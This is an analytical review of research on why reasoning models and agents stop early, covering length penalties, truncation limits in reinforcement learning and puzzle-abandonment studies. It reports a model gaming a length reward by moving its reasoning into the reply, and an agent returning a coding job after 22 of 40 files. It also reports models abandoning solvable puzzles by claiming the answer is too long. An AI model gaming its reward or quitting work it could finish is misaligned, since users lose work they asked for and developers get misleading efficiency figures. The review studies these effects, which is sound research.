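With a limit of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer scores 1 whether it takes 500 tokens or 3,999. Shorter attempts earn more reward only because they are less likely to be truncated. An attempt that would have reached the right answer at token 4,200 is cut off and scores the same as a wrong one.

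As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model has used most of its token limit. If it answers now, it will be right with probability 0.50. If it continues, there is a probability t that it will be truncated before it finishes and score zero. If it does finish, it will be right with probability 0.80.

expected reward for answering now = 0.50

expected reward for continuing = 0.80 × (1 − t)

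Stopping earns more reward on average when t, the chance of truncation, exceeds 1 − 0.50/0.80, which is 0.375. If the risk is often higher than that when the model reaches this point in training, reinforcement learning favors answering at once. Suppose a developer then releases the model with a much higher output cap, and the chance of truncation is 2%. Continuing would give the right answer 78.4% of the time, compared with 50% for answering at once, so the learned habit lowers accuracy by about 28 percentage points.

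A model can learn to stop early without calculating that doing so earns more reward. Training only has to sample both lucky guesses made just before the token limit and sound reasoning that the limit cuts off, and reward the guesses more. For the habit to depend on the budget, the model also needs some sign of where the limit is. Hou and colleagues stated the limit in the system prompt during training. Without such a sign, a model could only learn to be briefer in general.

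A hard length limit can affect training even when nobody is trying to shorten the output. *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* (2026) describes training a model to answer questions about 64,000 to 128,000 tokens of text. The training was meant to improve comprehension, but truncated responses still scored zero.

DAPO, an open training method from 2025, applies a penalty that begins shortly before the length limit and grows as the output approaches it. An attempt's length can therefore reduce its reward even while it still has room to finish.

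### Length penalties

A length penalty can make stopping early the higher-reward choice even with no risk of truncation. In a second invented example, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the penalty is 0.05 for every 1,000 tokens. Another 4,000 tokens of reasoning would raise the chance of a correct answer by 15 percentage points. This would add 0.15 to the expected reward but incur a penalty of 0.20, so training favours stopping. Continuing would raise the expected reward only if the same gain took fewer than 3,000 tokens.

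Whether that counts as a mistake depends on why the developer chose 0.05. If they would give up five points of accuracy to save 1,000 tokens, they got what they wanted. If they chose the number because it kept training stable, the model's users get a trade-off between accuracy and tokens that nobody intended.

The developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from 2025, compared the lengths of different attempts at the same problem instead of setting a fixed price per token. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, give the reward in this form, where x is 0 for the shortest attempt in the group and 1 for the longest:

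x = (length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

reward for a correct answer = 1 + α × (0.5 − x)

reward for a wrong answer = the smaller of 0 and α × (0.5 − x)

In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues set α to 0.4. A correct answer earns 1.2 if it is the shortest attempt and 0.8 if it is the longest. A wrong answer earns 0 if its length is in the lower half of the range. Above that, its reward falls with length, reaching −0.2 for the longest attempt.

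Any correct answer therefore scores higher than any wrong one. But when the model can't yet solve a problem and all eight attempts are wrong, their scores differ only by length, and the longest attempts score lowest. The formula then pushes the model towards failing quickly on problems where more reasoning might have helped. Under ThinkPrune's reward, eight wrong attempts would all score zero, so the model would learn nothing from them.

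Some newer designs penalise length only in successful attempts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a penalty of this kind that applies only on prompts where the success rate is above a threshold. The reference length is a chosen percentile of the successful attempts' lengths. An attempt can exceed it by some margin without penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows up to a maximum. The developers say that this improved generalisation and slowed the growth in output length during training.

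*Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains agents to judge computer code, sets similar conditions for its length penalty. The penalty applies to an attempt only if it scores at least 0.9 and is long compared with the best attempts in its group, and if at least a quarter of the group shares the top score. A lone success on a difficult problem keeps its full reward however long it took.

### Budgets stated in the prompt

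Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to match the length of its reasoning to a number in the prompt. They added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each training problem, with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. Their first version, L1-Exact, had this reward for a target of n tokens:

reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |n − tokens used|

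Missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction lowers the reward by 0.3. If the target is 4,000 tokens and the model solves the problem in 1,000, it receives a reward of only 0.1. The reward therefore discourages stopping early, even when the model has finished.

The researchers then trained L1-Exact further to treat the number as a maximum. For the resulting model, L1-Max, the reward was:

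reward = correctness × (α × (n − tokens used) + 0.5), limited to between 0 and 1

A correct answer that uses exactly the maximum earns 0.5. If α is again 0.0003, an answer must finish about 1,667 tokens below the maximum to earn the full reward. Suppose the maximum is 4,000 tokens, and take invented success rates again. A model that uses all 4,000 tokens and is right 80% of the time earns 0.40 on average. If it stops at 2,300 tokens and is right half the time, it earns 0.50 on average. A model can therefore earn more by stopping early even if it would never have exceeded the budget.

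This didn't noticeably hurt L1-Max's average accuracy, which matched that of a version trained with the same 4,000-token cap and no length reward. L1-Exact was about one point behind. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, both L1 models beat budget forcing by 20 to 25 percentage points. Aggarwal and Welleck attribute part of this gap to the trained models fitting a whole solution into the budget.

L1 also shows that reinforcement learning can tie stopping to a number stated in the prompt. The tests allowed up to 8,000 tokens, so a model told to think for 512 had plenty of room left when it stopped. On mathematics, L1's average length was within about 3% of the target. Accuracy was lower with smaller stated budgets, but users of such a model would have asked for a short answer, so this is compliance with a budget. It would become the kind of early stopping this report covers if the number in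 the prompt were wrong, or if the model responded the same way to a number that was never meant as an instruction.

Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, wanted reasoning models that would run on a phone. They stated a budget B of 1,000, 3,000, 4,000 or 6,000 tokens in the prompt and used what they call a soft barrier:

reward = correctness × length factor

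length factor = 1 up to (1 − m) × B tokens, and 0 above (1 + m) × B tokens, with a straight line in between

The setting m controls the width of the slope. If B is 4,000 and m is 0.25, a correct answer earns the full reward up to 3,000 tokens, half the reward at 4,000 (the whole budget), and none at 5,000 or more. BudgetThinker's reward, by contrast, was highest for an answer that used exactly the whole budget.

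### Reasoning that moved into the reply

Bondarenko and colleagues first penalised only the tokens in the reasoning trace. The model soon learned to write the end-of-reasoning marker early and continue reasoning at length in its reply. This shortened the reasoning that the reward measured, but the phone would still have had to generate all the text.

The researchers responded by penalising the combined length of the reasoning and reply, so that moving text from one to the other no longer reduced the penalty. They say this stopped the exploit, and that the model kept its usual format of a reasoning trace followed by an answer even though they no longer rewarded it.

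They say they saw this in early training runs but don't say how often. It is still the clearest exploit of a length reward in this literature, and other developers could easily check for it by seeing whether replies grow as reasoning traces shrink. A developer who counted only reasoning tokens would have reported a large token saving that didn't exist.

In this case, reinforcement learning taught the model to end its reasoning trace because doing so raised the score, whether or not the reasoning was complete. Only that part applies to early stopping, because the model kept working after it had supposedly finished thinking.

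### How models adapt to a length limit

Wu and colleagues studied what happens during this kind of training, mostly using a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the basic version, attempts could run up to 16,000 tokens, but only correct answers of 4,000 tokens or fewer earned a reward.

During training, the average output length first fell steeply, from about 6,000 tokens to about 2,000. It then levelled off, while accuracy kept changing and often recovered. The researchers think the model first learns to fit within the limit and then learns to reason better inside it. An average of half the 4,000-token limit doesn't by itself show that the model stops too soon, because many of the training problems need fewer than 4,000 tokens.

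The results depended heavily on the difficulty of the training problems. Wu and colleagues called a problem easy if the model solved it in more than half of eight attempts, and hard otherwise. Training on only the easy problems was stable and gave AIME 2025 results comparable to those from training on the full set. Training on only the hard problems made response length collapse and accuracy drop sharply on several benchmarks.

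Part of their explanation lies in how the training method weighs each attempt against the others at the same problem:

weight = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A success gets a weight of about 1.73 if one attempt in four succeeds, but only about 0.58 if three in four do. A rare success on a hard problem therefore changes the model about three times as much as a success on an easier one. Under a length limit every success is short, so the model may learn to be brief as well as to do the mathematics. In one example, the model trained on hard problems skipped its double-checking. A controlled comparison showed the collapse, but the explanation for it is the researchers' interpretation.

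The experiments also varied which attempts the training ignored. When it ignored all wrong answers, the only remaining contrast was between short correct answers, which scored 1, and long correct answers, which scored 0. Response length collapsed, and the model stopped reasoning altogether. This was the most extreme shortening in any of these experiments, though the reward seems harmless because the model learned only from correct answers.

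When the training instead ignored every attempt over the limit, right or wrong, the model was no longer penalized for overlong outputs and started to produce them. Nearly all of them were wrong. Capping attempts at 4,000 tokens in training, instead of letting them run to 16,000 and scoring the long ones zero, gave the best balance. The researchers think this works because the wrong attempts are then short too, which weakens the model's false association between short answers and correct ones.

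### When the room comes back

If the first illustration is right, a model trained under a tight token limit will lose accuracy when it has plenty of tokens. Three of the studies tested their models with up to about 32,000 tokens, far above the training limits, and found some version of this loss.

Hou and colleagues trained QwQ-32B in three rounds, with limits of 4,000, 3,000 and then 2,000 tokens. On the AIME 2024 problems, its average output fell from 13,822 tokens to 7,631, and its accuracy fell from 78.8% to 72.5%. On the easier MATH-500, its output also fell by about half, but its accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.8%.

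Bondarenko and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 before and after training with the soft barrier. In the first four columns, software forced an answer when the tokens ran out.

| Tokens allowed | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 34% | 57% | 73% | 83% | 95% |
| Accuracy after | 62% | 78% | 85% | 90% | 92% |

The trained model did much better when tokens were scarce and three points worse when they weren't. Many users would accept that tradeoff, since its outputs were about 2.4 times shorter on average. Another training setting made the tradeoff more extreme, with scores of 72% at 1,000 tokens and 90% at 32,000.

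Wu and colleagues compared several rewards. The one from Kimi k1.5 did best with 2,000 tokens available, so a developer who tested only at that budget would have chosen it. But its accuracy stagnated or collapsed with 32,000 tokens.

These losses are consistent with early stopping but don't establish it. Training may have weakened the models in some other way, and none of the studies extended the shortened traces to see whether more reasoning would have produced the right answers. The ThinkPrune models could also exceed their training limit. After training with a limit of 2,000 tokens, QwQ-32B still averaged more than 7,000 on AIME problems. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could still reason at length on difficult problems.

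Much of the shortening was also harmless or even helpful. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's average output across four mathematics benchmarks fell from 10,355 tokens to 3,574, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 56.8% to 57.4%. In an example from Hou and colleagues, Suzanne walks four miles every third day, and the model must find the fewest miles she can walk in February. Under budget forcing at 2,000 tokens, the original model spent 453 tokens on understanding the question, ran out before its reasoning was settled, and answered 40. The trained model spent 166 tokens on that step and had enough left to work out that Suzanne could start later in the month, which gives 36.

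A model that learns to be brief in one subject can also become brief in others. Wu and colleagues trained their models only on mathematics, but the models' behaviour on programming problems changed in much the same way. Hou and colleagues' small model, also trained only on mathematics, cut its output on the science questions in GPQA from 10,072 tokens to 4,639 with no loss of accuracy. If early stopping is a form of misgeneralisation, it would require this kind of transfer, although the transfer did little damage in these cases.

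Average accuracy may hide some of the damage. Wu and colleagues applied their best recipe to Qwen3-30B-A3B and tested it on AIME 2025. Average accuracy over eight attempts stayed at 60.8%, but the share of problems that the model solved at least once fell from 83.3% to 76.7%. This drop of two problems out of thirty could easily be chance. The results would also look like this if the model had lost the ability to solve a few hard problems but become more reliable on the others.

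### One penalty at several training budgets

A more detailed test comes from Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*. Their models choose between listed options and give a probability for each, for example whether a company's policy requires it to approve, deny or escalate a request. When a model is unsure, it first writes a reasoning trace of up to 4,096 tokens. The reward for a trace was:

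reward = score after reasoning − score before reasoning − 0.0001 × (tokens over B)

The scores measure how good the model's probabilities are. The penalty is zero up to the training budget B and 0.1 for a trace that runs 1,000 tokens over. Traces of eight tokens or fewer receive no reward, so that the model can't gain reward by leaving the trace empty.

The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model with different values of B. They tested it on questions similar to its training questions and on DecisionPivot, a set of generated problems that often need explicit calculation. Most DecisionPivot problems come in pairs that differ in one detail, and the model has to get both right.

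| Training | Traces that finished | Mean tokens | Accuracy on familiar questions | Accuracy on DecisionPivot pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 89.5% | 1,140 | 74.4% | 60.4% |
| B = 512 | 99.7% | 511 | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| B = 2,048 | 99.3% | 677 | 74.3% | 59.2% |
| B = 3,072 | 99.3% | 722 | 74.8% | 59.9% |
| No length penalty | 91.6% | 1,186 | 74.5% | 61.7% |

(The shares of finished traces and the token counts are for the familiar questions.)

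On familiar questions, the tightest budget cut token use by more than half without reducing accuracy, but on DecisionPivot it lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. Accuracy on DecisionPivot was highest with no penalty, but about a third of the traces there hit the 4,096-token limit, compared with about a tenth at a budget of 3,072. Zhuang and colleagues chose 3,072 for the models they released.

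The accuracy loss came from problems that needed long reasoning. On problems where the 4B model had used between 2,048 and 4,095 tokens before this training, accuracy dropped by 5.9 points with a budget of 2,048 tokens and by 4.2 points with a budget of 3,072. On problems where it had used fewer than 512 tokens, accuracy rose by 2.5 points with the 2,048-token budget.

In the 9-billion-parameter model, the same kind of training mostly helped the model finish its traces. The share that finished rose from 45.9% to 93.9%, and the mean length fell by 65%, from 2,494 tokens to 868. If every unfinished trace used all 4,096 tokens, the finished ones averaged about 610 tokens before training and 660 after, so the whole saving came from traces that used to reach the limit. DecisionPivot accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.9%. But even here, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on problems that had taken between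 2,048 and 4,095 tokens before training.

For the 4B model, the same arithmetic gives finished traces of about 790 tokens before training, 700 after training with a budget of 3,072, and 500 after training with a budget of 512. The tight budget therefore shortened reasoning that would have ended anyway, and accuracy on DecisionPivot also fell most in this case.

In a further experiment on an earlier version of the model, the researchers replaced the part of the reward for good probabilities with random noise and kept the length penalty. Nearly all reasoning traces still finished, so the penalty was enough to teach the model to stop, whether or not stopping helped its decisions.

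### Length penalties in agents

These results concern single answers, whereas the complaints about early stopping are mostly about agents. Two studies of agents have tested length penalties directly.

*Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval* (2026) trains an agent to find images through a series of searches. When the agent was rewarded only for correctness, its searches grew longer during training and more of them used up their budget. The researchers then subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for each step. At 0.02 per step, the agent took fewer steps and was about as accurate as before. At 0.05, it took even fewer steps but was less accurate, so this fairly small increase in the penalty was enough to remove useful steps as well as wasted ones.

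The agents in *Beyond the Verdict* showed a similar loss in a comparison run with the penalty always on. The median response shrank from 17,200 tokens to 12,900, the median number of turns fell from 10 to 7, and the rate of what the paper calls hack success fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. (In programming contests, a hack usually means an input that exposes a faulty program, not an exploit of a reward.) The researchers conclude that a constant penalty can reduce exploration, and they switch theirs on only in some phases of training. The effect is small and comes from one run, but the agent learned to take fewer turns as well as to write less.

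Neither agent handed unfinished work back to a user, as the coding agent did when it stopped after 22 of 40 files. Training could have rewarded stopping there if the checker gave partial credit. Suppose the reward is the share of files converted, minus a penalty for each token used. The other 18 files are worth 0.45 and need about 65,000 tokens, so stopping earns a higher reward if the penalty is more than about 0.007 per 1,000 tokens. A length penalty on failed attempts, as in the Kimi k1.5 reward, could have a similar effect on jobs that the agent almost never completed in training, because a short failure would score better than a long one. Both explanations are conjectures about how an agent might learn to stop early, and neither describes the training of a known agent.

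### Length rewards in released models

Developers use length rewards in models they release. The Korean company NAVER trained a model for about 300 steps with L1-Exact's reward and then about 100 with L1-Max's, according to *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025). The prompts contained "Think for maximum N tokens", with N between 1,024 and 16,384. Training for the MiMo-V2.6 and StartLux-Decision models also included length penalties.

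Kimi K3 is the closest case to a link between a length penalty and a suspicious behaviour, because it was reportedly trained with such a penalty and compacts its context early unless told to wait. But Devoto and colleagues' account of the penalty is second-hand, and Kimi's (2026) announcement of the model left the training details to a separate technical report. *Beyond the Verdict* says that a 2026 report by the Kimi team inspired its own length control. This is consistent with K3 having had a length penalty, but the report could be about another Kimi model. How much such a penalty could encourage early stopping would depend on its strength and on whether it applied to failed attempts.

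No study has yet connected a known length reward to early stopping in a deployed agent. StartLux-Decision comes nearest, because Zhuang and colleagues published the reward and measured a loss on long problems in models they released. However, they varied the budget used in training, not how many tokens the model was told it had left. Developers at Cognition and Anthropic have seen Claude models wrap up early, but they have not reported a length reward that could have caused it.

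To link early stopping to a length reward, a developer would have to train two copies of an agent that differ only in that reward, then give both the same long tasks and more than enough tokens to finish them. The developer could then change the stated budget to see whether the copy trained with the length reward stops sooner when tokens seem short, and let it continue to see how much of the unfinished work it could have completed.

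## Models that abandon puzzles they have room to solve

Puzzles test early stopping more cleanly than coding jobs do, because researchers can work out in advance how long a full solution is and whether it fits within a model's limit. For example, the 255 moves for an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi take a few thousand tokens to write out, so a model with a limit of 60,000 tokens that gives up on them has enough room to finish. It may still be unable to solve the puzzle, and most of the argument over these experiments is about whether models stopped because of length or would have failed anyway.

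### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and increased the size step by step. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the last two could write up to 64,000 tokens. Reasoning traces grew longer with the puzzles at first, then began to shrink near the size at which accuracy collapsed to almost zero, although most were far below the token limit. They shortened most in o3-mini and less in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers concluded that these models can't scale their reasoning past a certain difficulty.

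Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models were declining to write out very long answers. When a Twitter user repeated the Tower of Hanoi test, one output read, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Lawsen also estimated how many tokens a full answer needs for n disks, at ten tokens a move:

tokens ≈ 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) + a fixed overhead

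The Tower of Hanoi takes about 41,000 tokens to solve with twelve disks and about 82,000 with thirteen, so twelve is the most that fits within the 64,000-token limit. Most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks. Lawsen took this as a sign that the models chose to stop, perhaps because they misjudged their own limits. But we would also expect accuracy to collapse that far below the limit if the models couldn't solve the puzzle.

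Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The test shows that the models know the method, but not that they could carry out thousands of moves without a mistake, since the program is a textbook exercise.

Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing in the reply, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying that he had meant it as obvious satire. The reply was still right about one error. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, and if the boat has three seats, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple researchers had scored models as failing these unsolvable versions. They have since limited that puzzle to fewer than six pairs and dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles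 with more than twelve disks.

Their revised paper also answers the argument about length. With eight disks, models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 or 50 of 255, only a few hundred tokens into the answer. In River Crossing, they failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Stating the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Removing random sampling from DeepSeek-R1 didn't help either, which rules out one kind of accidental slip. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model, Qwen3-4B, made 22 correct moves on a seven-disk puzzle and an illegal one at move 23. It continued with invalid moves and wrote at move 63 that all the disks had arrived, although the puzzle takes 127 moves.

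Given these results, a shortage of tokens, real or imagined, is a poor explanation for most of the collapse. The results don't explain why the reasoning traces got shorter. A model may produce little reasoning on the Tower of Hanoi because it can recall the standard method, in which each move follows mechanically from the last. Training may also have discouraged long attempts at hard problems because they were rarely rewarded. Neither side changed the stated budget to see whether the traces changed with it.

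The Apple study may also have missed some cases where models gave up. Shojaee and colleagues kept only samples that followed the requested format, including a list of moves, so their analysis probably excludes any response in which the model refused to give one.

### Counting the models that gave up

Igbinedion and colleagues at MIT counted how often six models gave up on the Tower of Hanoi, using language models to judge the reasoning traces. They classed a failure as "anxiety-driven" if the model abandoned the task while claiming to lack the resources for it, and as a failure of capability otherwise.

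The puzzles ranged from two to twelve disks, with 30 problems at each size except nine and eleven, which the researchers skipped to save resources, according to an appendix. Each of the six models attempted all 270 problems, for a total of 1,620 attempts, of which 1,585 were usable after errors in the services that ran the models. The 30 problems at each size seem to be one puzzle with different peg names and different starting and finishing pegs, so they provide less independent evidence than 30 different puzzles would.

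| Model | Share of failures classed as anxiety-driven | Accuracy, all sizes | Accuracy, 8 disks | Accuracy, 12 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 68% | 41% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 64% | 29% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 74% | 61% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 72% | 55% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 61% | 22% | 0% |

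Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 gave up on nearly all of the hardest puzzles. Sonnet 4.5 rarely did, even though the term "context anxiety" comes from its tendency to end tasks early in Cognition's coding agent. Abandoning a puzzle and ending a long coding task early may therefore be different behaviors. Anthropic's service gives Sonnet 4.5 a count of its remaining tokens, but the two Claude models differ in too many other ways to attribute the improvement to the count.

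The table also suggests that giving up may not have lowered accuracy much. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never gave up and had the lowest accuracy of the six. Sonnet 3.7 attributed most of its failures to length but still solved nearly as many puzzles as Sonnet 4.5. At twelve disks, no model solved more than 4%, whether or not it tried. Early stopping, as defined here, requires that continuing would probably have improved the result, which is unlikely at that size.

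A formula in Lawsen's reply shows why long lists are so unforgiving. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and one wrong token spoils the answer, then:

chance of a perfect answer = p^(number of tokens)

If a model makes an average of one mistake per 10,000 tokens and each Tower of Hanoi move takes 13 tokens, it has a 72% chance of listing every move correctly for eight disks, 26% for ten and about 0.5% for twelve. Lawsen objects that this calculation assumes models can't notice and adapt to their own limits. But a model that did notice might reasonably decide not to write out the 4,095 moves that twelve disks require.

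### How reliable the labels are

The judges had to count every phrase suggesting that the final answer would be "too long, impractical, or infeasible" to write out in full. This includes phrases expressing a belief that tokens will run out and phrases expressing a belief that nobody wants to read 4,095 lines, but only the first belief is about a token budget.

The paper is unclear about which judges produced the main results. Its description of the method mentions a panel, but an appendix says a single judge produced the main results and a panel of six checked them. The six were the same models that had attempted the puzzles, and any two of them agreed on 77.9% of traces.

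Three people also labelled 50 traces. Compared with their consensus, the judges flagged 21.2% of the traces they should have left unflagged and missed 20.0% of those they should have flagged. The people didn't agree well with each other either. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With error rates like these, the 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 10.7% for Sonnet 4.5 could all be false alarms, but the shares for Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 are too large for that.

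Some of the accuracy figures, such as 2% and 99%, are hard to reconcile with the design, because a model that either solves or fails each of 30 problems can only score in steps of about 3.3 percentage points. The paper doesn't explain this, so small differences in the accuracy table deserve little weight.

### How much room the models had

Igbinedion and colleagues meant every puzzle to fit within the models' output limits, but their own numbers contradict this for the Claude models. The prompt asked for each move as a sentence, such as "Move disk 1 from Peg A to Peg C", which takes about 13 tokens in most models' encodings and about 25 in Claude's. (Lawsen's estimate of ten was for the Apple study's more compact format.)

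| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 10 a move | Tokens at 13 a move | Tokens at 25 a move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 3,315 | 6,375 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 13,299 | 25,575 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 53,235 | 102,375 |

Both Claude models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, so neither could have written out the twelve-disk solution. When Sonnet 3.7 said that the answer was too long, it was right. (The accuracy table nevertheless credits Sonnet 4.5 with 2% at that size, which is another sign that something in the published numbers is off.)

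DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking had limits of 60,000 tokens. One list of the moves for twelve disks would fit, with fewer than 7,000 tokens left for reasoning. A model that worked through the moves in its trace and then repeated them in its answer would need over 106,000 tokens. Even at ten tokens a move, two lists would take about 82,000. Only o4-mini, with a limit of 128,000, had room for two lists.

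At ten disks or fewer, every model had enough room to list the moves twice, so the relevant count is how many of the abandoned puzzles were that small. Sonnet 3.7's accuracy figures imply about 86 failures in 270 puzzles, 30 of them at twelve disks. If the judges classed 73.4% of all its failures as anxiety-driven, that makes about 63. Excluding the twelve-disk puzzles, and assuming the model gave up on all 30, leaves 33 anxiety-driven failures out of 56, or 59%. So Sonnet 3.7, at least, still seems to abandon puzzles it has room to solve, though this estimate relies on the same imperfect labels and accuracy figures.

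### Whether overestimating length is the cause

Igbinedion and colleagues think that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a puzzle needs. To test this, they compared a model's estimate with the real count:

token ratio = estimated tokens ÷ actual tokens

A ratio above 1 is an overestimate. The researchers capped extreme values at the 1st and 99th percentiles to limit the effect of outliers. On average, models overestimated by about 24% in traces the judges had flagged and underestimated by 19% in the others. For a 10,000-token answer, that would mean estimates of 12,400 and 8,100 tokens.

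The paper describes this as overestimating what a task requires, but the researchers showed each model its finished solution and asked it to count the tokens in the final answer, excluding the reasoning. A model might misjudge the length of a finished solution and still predict the length of an unwritten one well, or the reverse. The texts also differed between the two groups. A model that gave up may have written only a few lines, so its estimate isn't comparable to that of a model that listed every move.

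A typical error of 24% is also too small to explain why a model gives up on eight or ten disks. Adding 24% to Claude's 6,375 tokens for eight disks gives about 7,900, an eighth of its limit. For ten disks the total is about 31,700, which is under half. The extra 24% would push a solution over the limit only at twelve disks, and only for models whose limit was around 60,000 to 65,000. Some errors could be much larger than the average. Otherwise, a model would also have to believe that its limit was far lower than it was, and the researchers didn't ask about that.

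They also used a regression to measure what giving up costs:

accuracy = baseline + β × (1 for a flagged trace, 0 otherwise) + model effect + disk-count effect

The last two terms adjust for model ability and puzzle difficulty, so β reflects the remaining difference in accuracy between flagged and unflagged traces. It was −0.153, so accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower for flagged traces. According to the paper's introduction, misestimating tokens predicts this loss, but the regression uses the judges' label, not the token ratio.

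Part of the loss follows almost by definition, since a model that refuses to list the moves can't get them right. Saying that the answer is too long may cause the rest, or a model that has lost track of the disks may be more likely both to say this and to get the answer wrong.

Among correct answers, flagged ones used about 2,300 more tokens (54% more, according to the paper). Igbinedion and colleagues suggest that worry about limits makes the solutions less efficient. The shortest list of moves is the same length whether or not the answer is flagged, so most of the extra tokens were probably reasoning. But a longer trace also gives a model more chances to remark on the answer's length, so the length may explain the remark. Flagged wrong answers were also longer than unflagged ones. This fits poorly with the idea that these models stopped early to save tokens, though the flagged failures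 may have come from larger puzzles.

### A second puzzle

The researchers repeated the test with shortest-path puzzles, in which the model must find the shortest route across a grid with blocked squares. They used eight grid sizes, from 5 × 5 to 12 × 12, with 30 problems each. Flagged traces were again less accurate, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

On these grids, correct answers with flagged traces used fewer tokens than those without, whereas on the Tower of Hanoi they used more. The paper says that the effects mirror each other, but only the accuracy result does.

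The answers were also much shorter than the paper suggests. It estimates about 6,900 tokens for the largest grid by assuming the model draws the whole grid after every move. The prompt allows only one short line per move, such as "Move UP", in the final answer. A 12 × 12 grid takes about 24 moves, so the answer should fit in a few hundred tokens at most. A model that thought this was too long to write would have made a far worse mistake than any on the Tower of Hanoi. It is at least as likely that the judges raised false alarms.

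### Training a model not to give up

The strongest part of the study is an experiment that tried to change the behaviour. Igbinedion and colleagues collected correct solutions from several frontier models and from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They discarded every solution whose trace the judges had flagged and trained GPT-OSS-20B to imitate the reasoning in the rest. As a control, they trained another copy on the same amount of unfiltered data. They trained on even numbers of disks and tested on odd ones to see whether the effect generalised to new sizes.

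The share of flagged traces fell from 5% to 2% at three disks, from 28% to 12% at five and from 63% to 34% at seven. The paper's claim of a reduction of over 50% holds at three and five disks, but the reduction was 46% at seven, where the behaviour was most common.

| Test | Accuracy before training | After training on unflagged traces | After training on all correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
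| Hanoi, 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Grid, 5 × 5 | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| Grid, 7 × 7 | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Grid, 9 × 9 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The seven-disk result comes closest in the study to showing what happens when a model is allowed to continue. If the test used 30 puzzles, about nine fewer traces were flagged after training, while correct answers rose from one to two. The trained model's wrong answers now included reasoning traces of up to 38,000 tokens, so it had done more than stop mentioning length. Most of the extra effort still ended in wrong answers. For this small model, giving up on seven disks had barely reduced accuracy and had saved many tokens.

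The results with five disks are more encouraging. The copy trained on unflagged traces solved about 25 of 30 puzzles and the control only 14, so the filter made a real difference. But models say that an answer is too long mainly on large puzzles, so the filter would also have removed many of the longest examples, and this may be why it helped, rather than the removal of talk about length. A fairer control would have removed equally long traces at random. On the 5 × 5 grids, most of the improvement appeared without the filter.

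This still makes it plausible that developers can train the behaviour down without a larger model or more tokens, but it doesn't show that doing so would recover many solutions. A test on Sonnet 3.7 or DeepSeek-R1 at eight disks would be more informative, because those models had plenty of room in their token budgets and solved a fair share of the puzzles.

### Agents that expect to finish

Lin and colleagues asked agents to forecast the work ahead and found that they underestimated it. This is evidence against the idea that models give up because they generally overestimate how much work remains.

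The researchers first recorded five models working without a budget, then replayed each recording, one turn at a time, to the model that had made it. At each turn, the model saw the total budget and how much it had used. It had to give a range for the amount it still needed, or answer "impossible" if it no longer expected to finish within the budget. The tasks were Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle, with a budget of 2,500 tokens), searching for answers to questions (3,500 tokens), fixing bugs in real software, and running a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage.

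In all twenty combinations of model and task, the model underestimated how many tokens it still needed more often than it overestimated. Weaker models were more optimistic. On runs that eventually failed, models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and changed their forecast sharply only in the last fifth of the run. An agent with this bias should run out of tokens unexpectedly more often than it stops with tokens to spare.

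The forecasts weren't precise either. On the software tasks, the share of predicted ranges that contained the true figure went from 6.5% for Qwen3-235B to 44.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant. In the warehouse, the models predicted storage better than a simple rule that projects average use so far over the remaining turns, but the rule often predicted cost just as well. The coding agent that had converted 22 of 40 files could have used the same calculation to see that the other 18 would fit in its budget.

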